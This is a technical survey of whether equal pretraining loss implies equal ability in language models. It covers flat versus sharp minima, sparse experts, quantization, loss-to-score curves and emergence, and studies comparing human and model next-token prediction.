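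*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fragility to the usual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. Large steps tend to push a model out of sharp minima, because simple gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering η raises this limit, so training can settle in sharper minima. The study added noise to the parameters of five language models with public checkpoints and measured how much their predictions changed. Sensitivity rose with training, and later checkpoints also lost more accuracy in fine-tuning.

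On this evidence, the longer-trained base model is more capable but more fragile. People mostly use fine-tuned models, so this fragility still affects the capability they get.

### Testing flatness at matched loss

If fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by Δ, its pretraining loss becomes approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where θ stands for the original parameters and H for the Hessian. Two models can start with the same loss and move the same distance, yet the one with more curvature in the direction of movement will lose more of its earlier learning.

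Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by comparing models trained with AdamW, the standard method, with models trained using SAM, which seeks flat minima. At each step, SAM estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the loss most, and lowers the loss at that point. This roughly doubles the computation per step.

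In one experiment, 60-million-parameter models were trained on 192 billion tokens with either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned on code. When both had reached the same loss on code, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. This difference of 0.4 is about seven times the estimated loss gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. But these models had seen 3,200 tokens per parameter, and SAM's advantage was smaller after less training.

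Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW models that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models forgot less. This suggests that SAM did not help only by slowing training down, which would have the same effect as stopping early. On code, mathematics and music data, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, but the SAM models did not.

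They also tried the method on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the two versions performed about equally on a set of benchmarks, averaging 43.2 and 42.9. After fine-tuning on one collection of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the ordinary version, and after fine-tuning on instructions it lost 35% less. It had no such advantage when the fine-tuning data were about music.

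Flatness does not always predict downstream performance. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting chemical properties. With longer training, the loss of a 4.9-million-parameter model kept falling, but its linear-probe scores tended to get worse on 26 of the tasks. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness, did not reliably predict scores either.

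Sagawa and Kojima also found that the loss on the molecules used in the tests fell along with the pretraining loss, so the models were getting better at predicting these molecules as strings while their representations became less useful for classifying them. Larger models usually scored higher, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. Since these were small models of molecules, the results are stronger evidence against flatness as a general explanation than evidence about models of human language.

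### Sparse models that remember more than they can work out

Most of the comparisons so far involve fine-tuning or probes. Sparse models provide stronger evidence of unequal ability, because researchers have found differences by prompting them without fine-tuning.

An ordinary, dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, replaces part of each layer with many networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If it selects 2 of 64, only 1/32 of the expert parameters are active, so the model can hold many more parameters without much more computation.

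In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and sparse models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. At equal perplexity on new text from the training mixture, the sparse models did better than the dense ones on world knowledge questions and about as well on common sense and mathematics. At equal total parameters, the sparse models matched the dense ones on world knowledge but did worse on common sense and mathematics.

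Two artificial tasks showed the same pattern. In one, models had to memorise a phone book. The number of entries they could memorise depended on their total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, models had to find the shortest path through a network they had not seen. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

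#### Why experts help memory more

Facts are easy to divide among experts. If a model must store n facts and has K experts, the router can send each question to the expert that holds the answer, so each expert stores only about n/K facts. Jelassi and colleagues proved that, with the right number of experts, the number of active parameters needs to grow only as √(nm), where m is the width of the vectors that carry information through the model, compared with n for a dense model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, storing a million facts at a width of 100 would require 10,000 active parameters in the sparse model and a million in the dense one. The sparse model would still need about a million parameters in total, because every fact has to be stored somewhere.

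A problem that combines many pieces of information is harder to divide among experts. Suppose a model reads a list of roads and must say whether someone can get from one town to another through exactly one town in between. In a one-layer model, attention compresses the list into a vector of fixed width, and an expert then processes that vector. If the vector is too narrow to hold the necessary information, adding more experts cannot recover what is missing.

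With the same total number of parameters, a dense model can have vectors about √K times as wide as those of a model with K experts, or eight times as wide when K is 64. For large enough K, the dense model can solve the road problem and the sparse one can't. The proof applies to one layer, and a model with more layers could work through the roads in stages. But adding experts only lets a model store more. It doesn't widen the vectors or add layers.

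#### What equal loss implies about the other tokens

If two models have the same mean loss and one predicts facts better, it must predict something else worse. If its advantage is 0.2 nats on 5% of tokens, a disadvantage of about 0.0105 nats on each of the other 95% cancels it. A disadvantage that small might not show up in any test, which could be why the sparse models of Jelassi and colleagues recalled more facts without seeming to reason worse.

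Part of their advantage may come from the training text. The general mixture included the benchmarks' training sets, so a model that memorised well could have gained from seeing questions similar to those in the test. The sparse mathematics models also showed signs of memorising. Beyond a certain size, the gap between their performance on training problems and on new ones was larger than that of dense models, although they had seen each training problem only once.

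#### When a lower loss goes with worse mathematics

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a difference in reasoning as well. They trained sparse models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, scientific text and code. When the number of active experts was fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the loss on both training and new text. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose as the loss fell, but scores on the word problems of GSM8K stopped improving beyond some number of experts and sometimes fell.

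At the same training loss, the models that used more computation per token were better at reasoning. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, including inactive parameters, while factual recall kept improving with more parameters. Recall depends on more than parameter count, though, since Chinchilla recalled facts better than the larger Gopher after training on more data.

Nakamura and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning and, separately, gave the models more attempts at each problem. Neither removed the sparser models' disadvantage, so the models seem to differ in ability and not just in how easily that ability is elicited. GLM-4.5's developers had also reported markedly different reasoning in models with identical training loss.

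However, the problem did show up in the models' loss on the correct answers to GSM8K problems, which fell at first and then rose, much as their scores improved and then worsened. The mean loss over the whole training mixture hid this because gains on other text outweighed it, so models with equal mean loss had different losses on mathematical solutions.

This may also explain why Jelassi and colleagues found no difference in mathematics at equal perplexity. They trained their mathematics models and measured their perplexity on mathematical text, so the perplexity reflected much of what the tests required. The two studies used different designs, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. The studies also label some tests differently. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, counts as memorisation in one and common sense in the other. The contrast between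 memory and reasoning is therefore clearest for trivia questions and mathematics problems.

### Compression that the average barely registers

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization does this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding shifts all the parameters slightly, so it should degrade models at sharp minima more than models at flat ones.

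In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. That 0.06 difference is about the size of the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. Quantization did more damage to models trained for longer, and SAM reduced that damage by a factor of two or three. Two versions of OLMo-2-1B had nearly equal benchmark scores before compression, but the SAM version's scores fell 40% less afterward. Models learn nothing new from quantization, so the difference here is in robustness, not in how easily the models learn.

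A compressed model may answer some questions differently from the original even if the loss hardly changes. Suppose the original gives the right answer to a two-choice question a probability of 0.51, and compression lowers it to 0.49. The loss on that answer rises by only 0.04 nats, but the model now chooses the wrong option. If compression also turns an equal number of wrong answers into right ones, both the average loss and the accuracy can stay the same.

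Compression could also remove rare knowledge while barely raising the average loss. If a model forgot facts that matter on one token in 1,000, and its loss on each of those tokens rose by 3 nats, its mean loss would rise about as much as the printed scaling law predicts for training Chinchilla on 6% less data. Training on less data would probably make many predictions slightly worse, whereas the compressed model would have forgotten particular facts completely. To detect such changes, developers need to test rare facts separately and compare the compressed model's answers with the original's, question by question.

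## How test scores change as the loss falls

Most of the model pairs with equal loss and unequal ability came from interventions such as adding experts, fine-tuning or compression. When researchers train ordinary models of different sizes on the same text and test them by prompting alone, models with the same loss usually get almost the same scores. For such models, the score on each test follows a curve as the loss falls, and a small difference in loss produces a large difference in score only where that curve is steep.

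### One curve for models of different sizes

If a model's total loss on the correct answer to a question is ℓ, it gives that answer a probability of exp(−ℓ). The average training loss doesn't determine ℓ, because very little of the training corpus resembles the question. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether the average still predicts test scores. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer, architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' losses with their scores on 12 tests, six in each language.

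Du and colleagues mainly compared three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained them on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. When score was plotted against loss for each test, the points from all three models fell on one curve. The table gives the correlations between loss and score for the English tests. A rank correlation of −1 means that every fall in loss came with a higher score, and a linear correlation of −1 means that the points lay on a straight line.

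| Test | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Score starts to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | From the start |
| HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | From the start |
| RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | From the start |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | −0.978 | −0.988 | From the start |
| MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | At a loss of about 2.2 |
| GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | At a loss of about 2.2 |

High correlations alone are weak evidence. Loss falls and scores rise during any training run, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. The overlap between models is stronger evidence. A small model late in training scored the same as a large model that had reached the same loss much earlier.

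Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models separately, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate fully in each run. These models' scores largely fell on shared curves too. But all 28 stayed close to chance on the exams and mathematics problems, where even models that had learned nothing would have similar scores. The evidence that loss determines scores on the hardest tests therefore comes from the three large models.

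To check another family of models, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off published graphs for the first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of these points also lay on one curve for each test. Early in its training, however, the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the published graphs may have caused this, but they had no saved versions of the model to test.

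### What can change without moving the curve

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used models with only 14 to 600 million parameters but varied the training more. Some models trained on each document once, some trained on the same documents many times, and others also trained on paraphrases generated by another model. They plotted average accuracy on five tests against loss in bits per byte on held-out text, and all the runs fell on a single curve.

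Models this small rarely solve GSM8K problems or write working programs, so for harder tests Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers instead. Those points also fell on one curve. Qin and colleagues call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once you know a model's loss, knowing how it was trained would not help you predict its capability. That is a strong claim to base on averages, because two models could both stay on the curve even if one was better at reading and the other at common sense. All the training text, including the documents that were paraphrased, also came from one corpus.

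Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two architectures that differed in where they placed normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. They trained over a thousand models with 4 to 134 million parameters and randomly chosen settings. On tests easy enough for such small models, including the easier ARC science questions, scores followed the same trend in both designs as loss fell. In a wider comparison across six tests, the curves were sometimes noisy, and some did not rise steadily. Models with equal loss had a similar range of scores, so a model's loss did not determine its exact score.

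Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran the broadest comparison, with more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They compared each model's loss on general text, L_x, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y. The two were related by

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model can reach on each kind of text after training on a given corpus, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve.

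Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a small effect, and so did replacing Llama, which uses attention, with Mamba, which updates a fixed-size summary as it processes text. Changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost no effect.

Mamba's agreement with Llama need not conflict with the much worse recall of Hyena, another alternative to attention. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used short multiple-choice questions, which seldom require a model to copy a name from far back in a text. Their result therefore applies to the abilities those questions measure and doesn't rule out a difference in long-range recall.

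### Scores that stay at chance until a threshold

Du and colleagues found that scores on eight of the 12 tests improved from the beginning of training. The other four tests were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar collection of Chinese exams), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three large models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

Above the threshold of 2.2, even a large difference in loss had no visible effect on these scores. Models with losses of 2.5 and 2.3 would both get about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. The threshold applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text, so it can't be compared with the losses of Chinchilla or Gopher.

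Du and colleagues think scores on the four tests start improving late because the tests are harder. RACE has the same format as MMLU, for example, but it gives the model an article containing the answer. All four tests share a threshold, which Du and colleagues find surprising because the tests are so different. It is less surprising given that one test is a translation of another and the remaining two are both exams.

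They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold, the score above chance is

f(L) when L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on those data and N₀ is a constant. The model therefore passes the threshold when

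N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With α at 0.34, the exponent for model size in the 2022 scaling law, halving the distance between η and L∞ multiplies the required size by about 7.7. Two abilities could therefore have thresholds a few hundredths of a nat apart, and the second could still need a far larger model, which is nostalgebraist's worry. But the experiments showed only one threshold, well above the losses the models later reached, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reveal any others.

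### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

Researchers have described abilities as emergent when they appear suddenly as models grow. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of getting all five digits of a sum right rises from 3% to 33%, assuming the errors are independent. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, arithmetic scores improved much more smoothly.

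This explanation is convincing for long answers that must match exactly, but less so for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Accuracy can still hide gradual improvement there, because a question counts as wrong until the correct option becomes the most probable. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option, which also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

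The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It fell before the threshold, but this needn't mean the model was learning the subject. A model can lower its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, if it goes from always giving option A 100% to giving all four options 25%. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing, and by that standard the models made no real progress before the threshold.

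An earlier study found that the loss on correct answers falls smoothly on almost all tasks in BIG-Bench. Du and colleagues reply that the wrong options can become more probable at the same time. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 because it has learned what answers usually look like, so its loss on that answer falls by 2.3 nats. But if every wrong answer also becomes ten times as probable, the model is no better at picking the correct one. This could also explain why Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw Mamba's loss on correct ARC-Challenge answers follow a smooth curve although its accuracy never rose above chance.

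The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly dispute that scores jump suddenly, and the curves of Du and colleagues bend at a threshold and then climb gradually. The flat part before the threshold may not be perfectly flat. Chance error on the 14,042-question MMLU test is typically about 0.4 percentage points, so smaller improvements would be hard to see.

Scoring also can't explain every abrupt change. Wang and colleagues found sharp drops in the losses of individual tokens, even though loss is a continuous measure. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, because a program that almost runs may be useless to the person who asked for it. A smooth improvement in the model's predictions can therefore produce a sudden improvement in its usefulness.

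### How steep the curve is near the floor

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, proposed a simple formula for the average error on a set of tests:

error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. Since exp(L) is the perplexity, the formula describes a power law between perplexity and error. A small fall in loss, δ, lowers the error by about

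γ · (ε − error) · δ

The quantity in brackets is how far the model is above its starting score. It grows as the model improves, so equal falls in loss bring larger and larger gains. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, where smaller decreases in loss brought larger gains in accuracy at lower losses.

As an example, the formula can be fitted to the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla, using their losses under the printed scaling law. Guessing gives an error of 0.75, so ε is 0.75. The fit gives a γ of about 3.5 and a k of about 350.

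Another common choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off as scores approach their maximum. The logistic curve here runs from 25% to 100%. The table extends both curves in steps of 0.057 nats, the estimated gap between the two models.

| Loss | Exponential formula | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 (Gopher) | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1.94 (Chinchilla) | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 1.88 | 76.9% | 74.8% |
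| 1.82 | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| 1.77 | 101.8% | 86.3% |
| 1.69 (printed floor) | Over 100% | 91.4% |

Both curves fit the two models perfectly because each has two free constants. They differ by only two points at the next step, but separate quickly after that. Under the exponential formula, the gains grow with each step until accuracy passes 100% while the loss is still 0.08 nats above the floor, so the formula must fail before then. The 2024 refit of the scaling law makes the curve about twice as steep but doesn't remove the problem. Under the logistic curve, the gains shrink from 7.6 points to 7.2, 6.3 and 5.2.

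The finding of Sardana and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these curves, because a logistic curve also steepens until its midpoint, which is 62.5% on MMLU. Small reductions in loss bring growing gains on a test that most models fail and shrinking gains on one that nearly all of them pass. The steepness near the floor therefore depends on how hard the test is for models at that loss.

The formula of Mayilvahanan and colleagues leaves the same question open for the loss on correct answers. The slope of their curve is

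κK · (L_x − E_x)^(κ−1)

If κ is below 1, this slope grows as the loss on general text approaches its floor, so the last small reductions in that loss have the largest effects, whereas if κ is above 1, the slope shrinks towards zero. κ depends on the training text and the test, so the pattern can differ between abilities.

#### When the loss looks flat but classification improves

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained models to generate images piece by piece and then fine-tuned them to classify photographs. As the models grew, their image-generation loss levelled off, but their classification error kept falling smoothly.

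This may be partly because a small change in total loss can be a large share of the reducible loss, as it was for Chinchilla and Gopher. For images, most of the total loss comes from unpredictable details of colour and texture, but a classifier may need exactly the information that the reducible part reflects, such as which animal is in the picture.

The result is among the best evidence that useful abilities can improve when the loss hardly changes. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the models generated images and the researchers fine-tuned them before testing. Liu and colleagues found that larger models can be easier to fine-tune than smaller ones with the same loss, so some of the gain may have come from size and not from the last reduction in loss.

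### Tests on which lower loss does not help

In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on different amounts and kinds of text and then fine-tuned them to translate. When the pretraining text suited the translation task, more of it lowered the loss on translations and raised their quality scores. When the text suited the task less well, the quality scores sometimes fluctuated or fell with more pretraining, even though the translation loss kept falling.

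Measuring loss on the task itself, instead of on general text, therefore didn't prevent the failure. One reason is that loss measures the probability of each token in a reference translation given the earlier reference tokens, while the quality score compares the reference with a translation the model writes itself. A model can assign more probability to the reference and still write a translation that matches it less closely.

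Predictions also often fail on other kinds of test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On others, scores may stay at chance and then rise, fall as models grow, or fall and later recover.

Models with the same loss can have the same abilities even if the curve relating test scores to loss is irregular. Suppose every model scores 40% at a loss of 2.4, 35% at 2.2 and 50% at 2.0. Loss would determine the score exactly, but nobody could have predicted the rise to 50% from the first two points. Lourie and colleagues (2026) expect models trained on the same text to share a curve, but accept that its shape may be impossible to know in advance. The 39% figure is therefore evidence against forecasting scores with simple formulas, but only weak evidence against a shared curve.

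Even if all models follow the same curve relating test scores to loss, its shape so far may not predict how scores will change when the loss next falls. This matters for the last few hundredths of a nat.

### Predicting scores from token probabilities

If averaging hides useful information, a forecast based on the losses of individual tokens should be better than one based on the mean loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's scores will change during training.

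NeuNeu receives three kinds of information:

- the model's scores so far on a test;
- the amount of computation between those scores and up to the point it has to predict;
- the probabilities the model currently gives to the correct tokens in a text of 256,000 tokens.

Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 training corpora. They then gave it the first 20% of new runs and used it to predict scores on 66 tests for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. A logistic curve based on mean loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers supplied it with the true future losses, which NeuNeu did not receive.

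A version of the network given only past scores achieved about 90% of this reduction in error, so the token probabilities account for about 0.16 points of the 1.57-point improvement. The table shows the average errors on five tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Logistic curve on mean loss | Past scores only | Past scores and mean probability | Past scores and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
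| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Compared with using past scores alone, adding token probabilities gave small but consistent gains. On MMLU, which has the hardest questions about knowledge and reasoning, the gain was only about 0.1 points. The last two columns show a larger difference, with an error on HellaSwag of 0.5 points using token probabilities and 1.8 using their mean. Past scores alone are a fairer baseline, because adding the mean often made the network less accurate than giving it no information about the text. A network can learn to ignore an unhelpful input, so this suggests that it used the mean badly.

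The token probabilities could help because they show which skills a model has learned, as Hu and colleagues suggest. They could also help because they reveal what kind of text the model trained on, since a model trained on a lot of code will predict code well. The second explanation would fit the finding that training data change the curve relating loss to scores. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and it forecasts how each run will progress instead of comparing models at the same loss.

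When Hu and colleagues applied the logistic curve to Pythia and to a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, its error was about four times as large as on new runs similar to those it was fitted to. These models differed from those runs in training text, size and architecture, so the test doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the larger error. In pairs of models with different training configurations, the curve correctly predicted which would have the higher final score 63.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for NeuNeu and 50% for guessing.

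### When one curve holds

Du et al., Qin et al. and Lourie et al. found shared curves because they kept the source of the training text fixed within each comparison. Isik et al. varied how well the text suited the task, and the logistic curve of Hu et al. had to cover many corpora. Mayilvahanan et al. provide the strongest evidence that this difference in training text explains much of the conflict, because they changed the data and the architecture separately.

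If one developer adds code to the training mixture and another adds novels, their models may reach the same average loss on a general text by improving on different tokens. Models trained on the same mixture tend to learn the same things in a similar order, so their average loss is a good guide to how much they have learned.

Training models on the same data isn't always enough to make loss a reliable guide to their test scores. Developers also need to measure loss on the same held-out text, in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ, and to test the models without fine-tuning them. Even then, loss can fail to predict scores when models use their parameters in very different ways. The sparse models that recalled facts well but reasoned worse were all trained on the same data. Loss can also fail to predict scores on tests of a narrow ability, such as finding one detail in a long document. The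 evidence that models follow the same curve is strongest for ordinary models on short questions, and it applies to scores averaged over many questions, not to whether two models will answer the same ones correctly.

Within those limits, a small difference in loss can be converted into a difference in score. The average slope between Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU is about 130 percentage points per nat, and at that slope a reduction of 0.03 nats raises the score by roughly four points. On a test where models still score at chance, the same reduction may not raise the score at all. The conversion is reasonable for two saved versions of one model, but not for Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because their developers trained them on different text and which model has the lower loss depends on the text used to measure it.

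## Why people lose to language models at predicting the next token

Models trained on the same text tend to get similar test scores when their losses are equal. People learn language from conversation and daily life as well as from reading, so comparing them with models tests whether loss can rank very different kinds of predictors. Even small models predict web text better than people do, though they write much worse.

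### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers paid 60 people $30 an hour to play a guessing game. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and the rest came from a Facebook group. Each player saw the start of a random passage, guessed which token came next, and then saw the right token before guessing the one after it.

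The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, did better than every player.

Practice made little difference. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours and scored between 26% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat models such as GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best people would probably lose to much larger models.

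The models could have had an unfair advantage if they had trained on the test passages. The GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile, which may include some of the same web pages. To check, the researchers compared the models' accuracy on passages from the Pile's training set and on held-out passages. The smallest model scored 48.1% on the training passages and 48.3% on the held-out ones, so memorising passages probably didn't help much.

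### Estimating a person's loss from pairs of tokens

Measuring a person's loss requires the probabilities they assign to tokens, not just their top guesses. Nobody can write down a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but people can compare two tokens at a time. In a second game, 54 people read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Players then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one.

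Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x, and y for the token that really came next. A comparison of x with y reveals the ratio r(x) = h(x)/h(y). Since a person's probabilities must add up to 1,

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary, including y itself. If there were only three tokens, and a person thought the two wrong ones were each half as likely as y, the sum would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and h(y) would be 0.5.

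With the real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 comparisons for every context. Most tokens are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the sum, so Shlegeris and colleagues used importance sampling, which estimates a sum from a sample that favours its largest terms:

1. Draw n tokens from GPT-2 small, which mostly produces likely ones.
2. Have people compare each of these tokens with y, which gives r(x).
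3. Multiply each ratio by g(y)/g(x), where g is GPT-2's probability. Dividing by g(x) corrects for drawing likely tokens more often.
4. Average the results. This estimates g(y)/h(y), the number of times more probability GPT-2 gave to the right token than people did.
5. Take the logarithm and average it over all contexts.

The result is the difference between the two losses:

L_people − L_GPT-2 ≈ average over contexts of log [(1/n) Σ r(x) · g(y)/g(x)]

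Suppose GPT-2 gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and a sampled alternative 0.1. If a person also thinks the alternative is half as likely as the right token, the term in the sum is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If they think the two are equally likely, the term is 1 × 2 = 2. If every term were 2, the person's probability for the right token would be half of GPT-2's, and their loss on it would be 0.69 nats higher.

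#### A score that rewards honest answers

GPT-2 always supplied the wrong candidate, so players could do well by spotting GPT-2's habits instead of judging which token was likely. If a player thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like a person, they would have had to answer 50% every time, and their answers would have revealed nothing about h.

The researchers designed the score to remove this incentive. Call the candidates a and b, and let p be the player's stated probability that a is real. The player earned g(a) · log p if a was real and g(b) · log(1 − p) if b was real. From the player's point of view, the chance that a is the real token and b the generated one is proportional to h(a) · g(b), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(b) · g(a). The expected score is therefore proportional to

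g(a) · g(b) · [h(a) log p + h(b) log(1 − p)]

GPT-2's probabilities now multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best answer, which is p = h(a)/(h(a) + h(b)). A player who thinks a is three times as likely as b should answer 75%, whatever they believe about GPT-2. In the actual game, the researchers rescaled the score so that an answer of 50% always earned zero.

The players made 1,640 comparisons in 120 contexts. Their estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's, and Shlegeris and colleagues say the differences between people and models are much larger than 0.5 bits, or 0.35 nats, per token. For comparison, Chinchilla's entire reducible loss is about 0.25 nats under the printed scaling law.

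### Was the contest fair?

People don't know how a tokenizer splits words. A player who correctly expects "unbelievable" may not know whether the first token is "un" or something longer. When the researchers kept only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the accuracy gap between people and models shrank a lot. They could not tell how much of the reduction was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. In the second game, keeping only the 84 contexts where the right token was a word didn't change the conclusion.

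In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) had people guess whole words as they worked through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast. Participants saw at most ten words at a time, and 50 people guessed each of about 5,000 words. The average participant was right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. The 28% is an average of individual scores, although Shlegeris and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people. The most common guess among the 50 was right about 37% of the time, so the crowd did as well as GPT-2 despite the ten-word limit.

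Poor calibration is a more serious problem for the second game. Someone who often says 99% but is right only 90% of those times has a high loss, even if they usually prefer the right token. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the high human perplexity, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. But poor calibration can't explain why people lost the first game, where only the top guess counted.

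The 11 answer levels also kept players from expressing extreme odds, such as one token being 10,000 times as likely as another, so the researchers also scored the models with their answers rounded to the same levels. Rounding further, to five or three levels, made the models' results much worse but hardly changed the players' results, which suggests that the players' finer distinctions contained little information.

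With only 120 contexts, the estimate is imprecise because losses vary widely from token to token. It is also biased in two opposite directions. One bias makes people look better at prediction than they are. A token that people find plausible but GPT-2 gives almost no probability should add a very large term to the sum, but GPT-2 seldom generates such a token, so a sample of about ten usually misses it. The researchers tested the method on a model very different from GPT-2 small and found that it could understate the loss by up to half a bit, even with about 40 samples.

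The other bias makes people look worse, because the method assumes that all players assign the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one player gives the right one 10% while another gives it 90%. Their separate losses average 1.20 nats, but averaging their ratios, as the formula does, gives a loss of 1.71. The study doesn't show how much players disagreed, so the size of this bias is unknown.

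A journal published the study in 2024, after reviewers had asked for some of these checks. One author then wrote that the original version had slightly overstated the results. The author had become less certain about GPT-2 small, but was still confident that people lose badly to the smallest models used in practice, which have around 1.6 billion parameters. The evidence for a large gap between people and GPT-3 is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact model size at which people start to lose.

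#### Predictions people don't know they are making

In online discussion of the study, one reader pointed out that we call a machine superhuman at Go because it beats the best players from a large population, who have trained for years. Participants in the study's prediction games had practiced for a few hours at most. A co-author guessed that even the best people, after training, would do worse than GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2.

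Another reader argued that the contest compared two different tasks. The model receives text directly, but a person has to read it on a screen and guess deliberately. The brain may predict words much better without conscious effort, and people might not have access to those predictions when they guess deliberately. Someone replied that a calculator is better at arithmetic than people even though it can't read a sum from a page. That is a good reason to care about what a model can do in practice, but it doesn't show how well the brain predicts.

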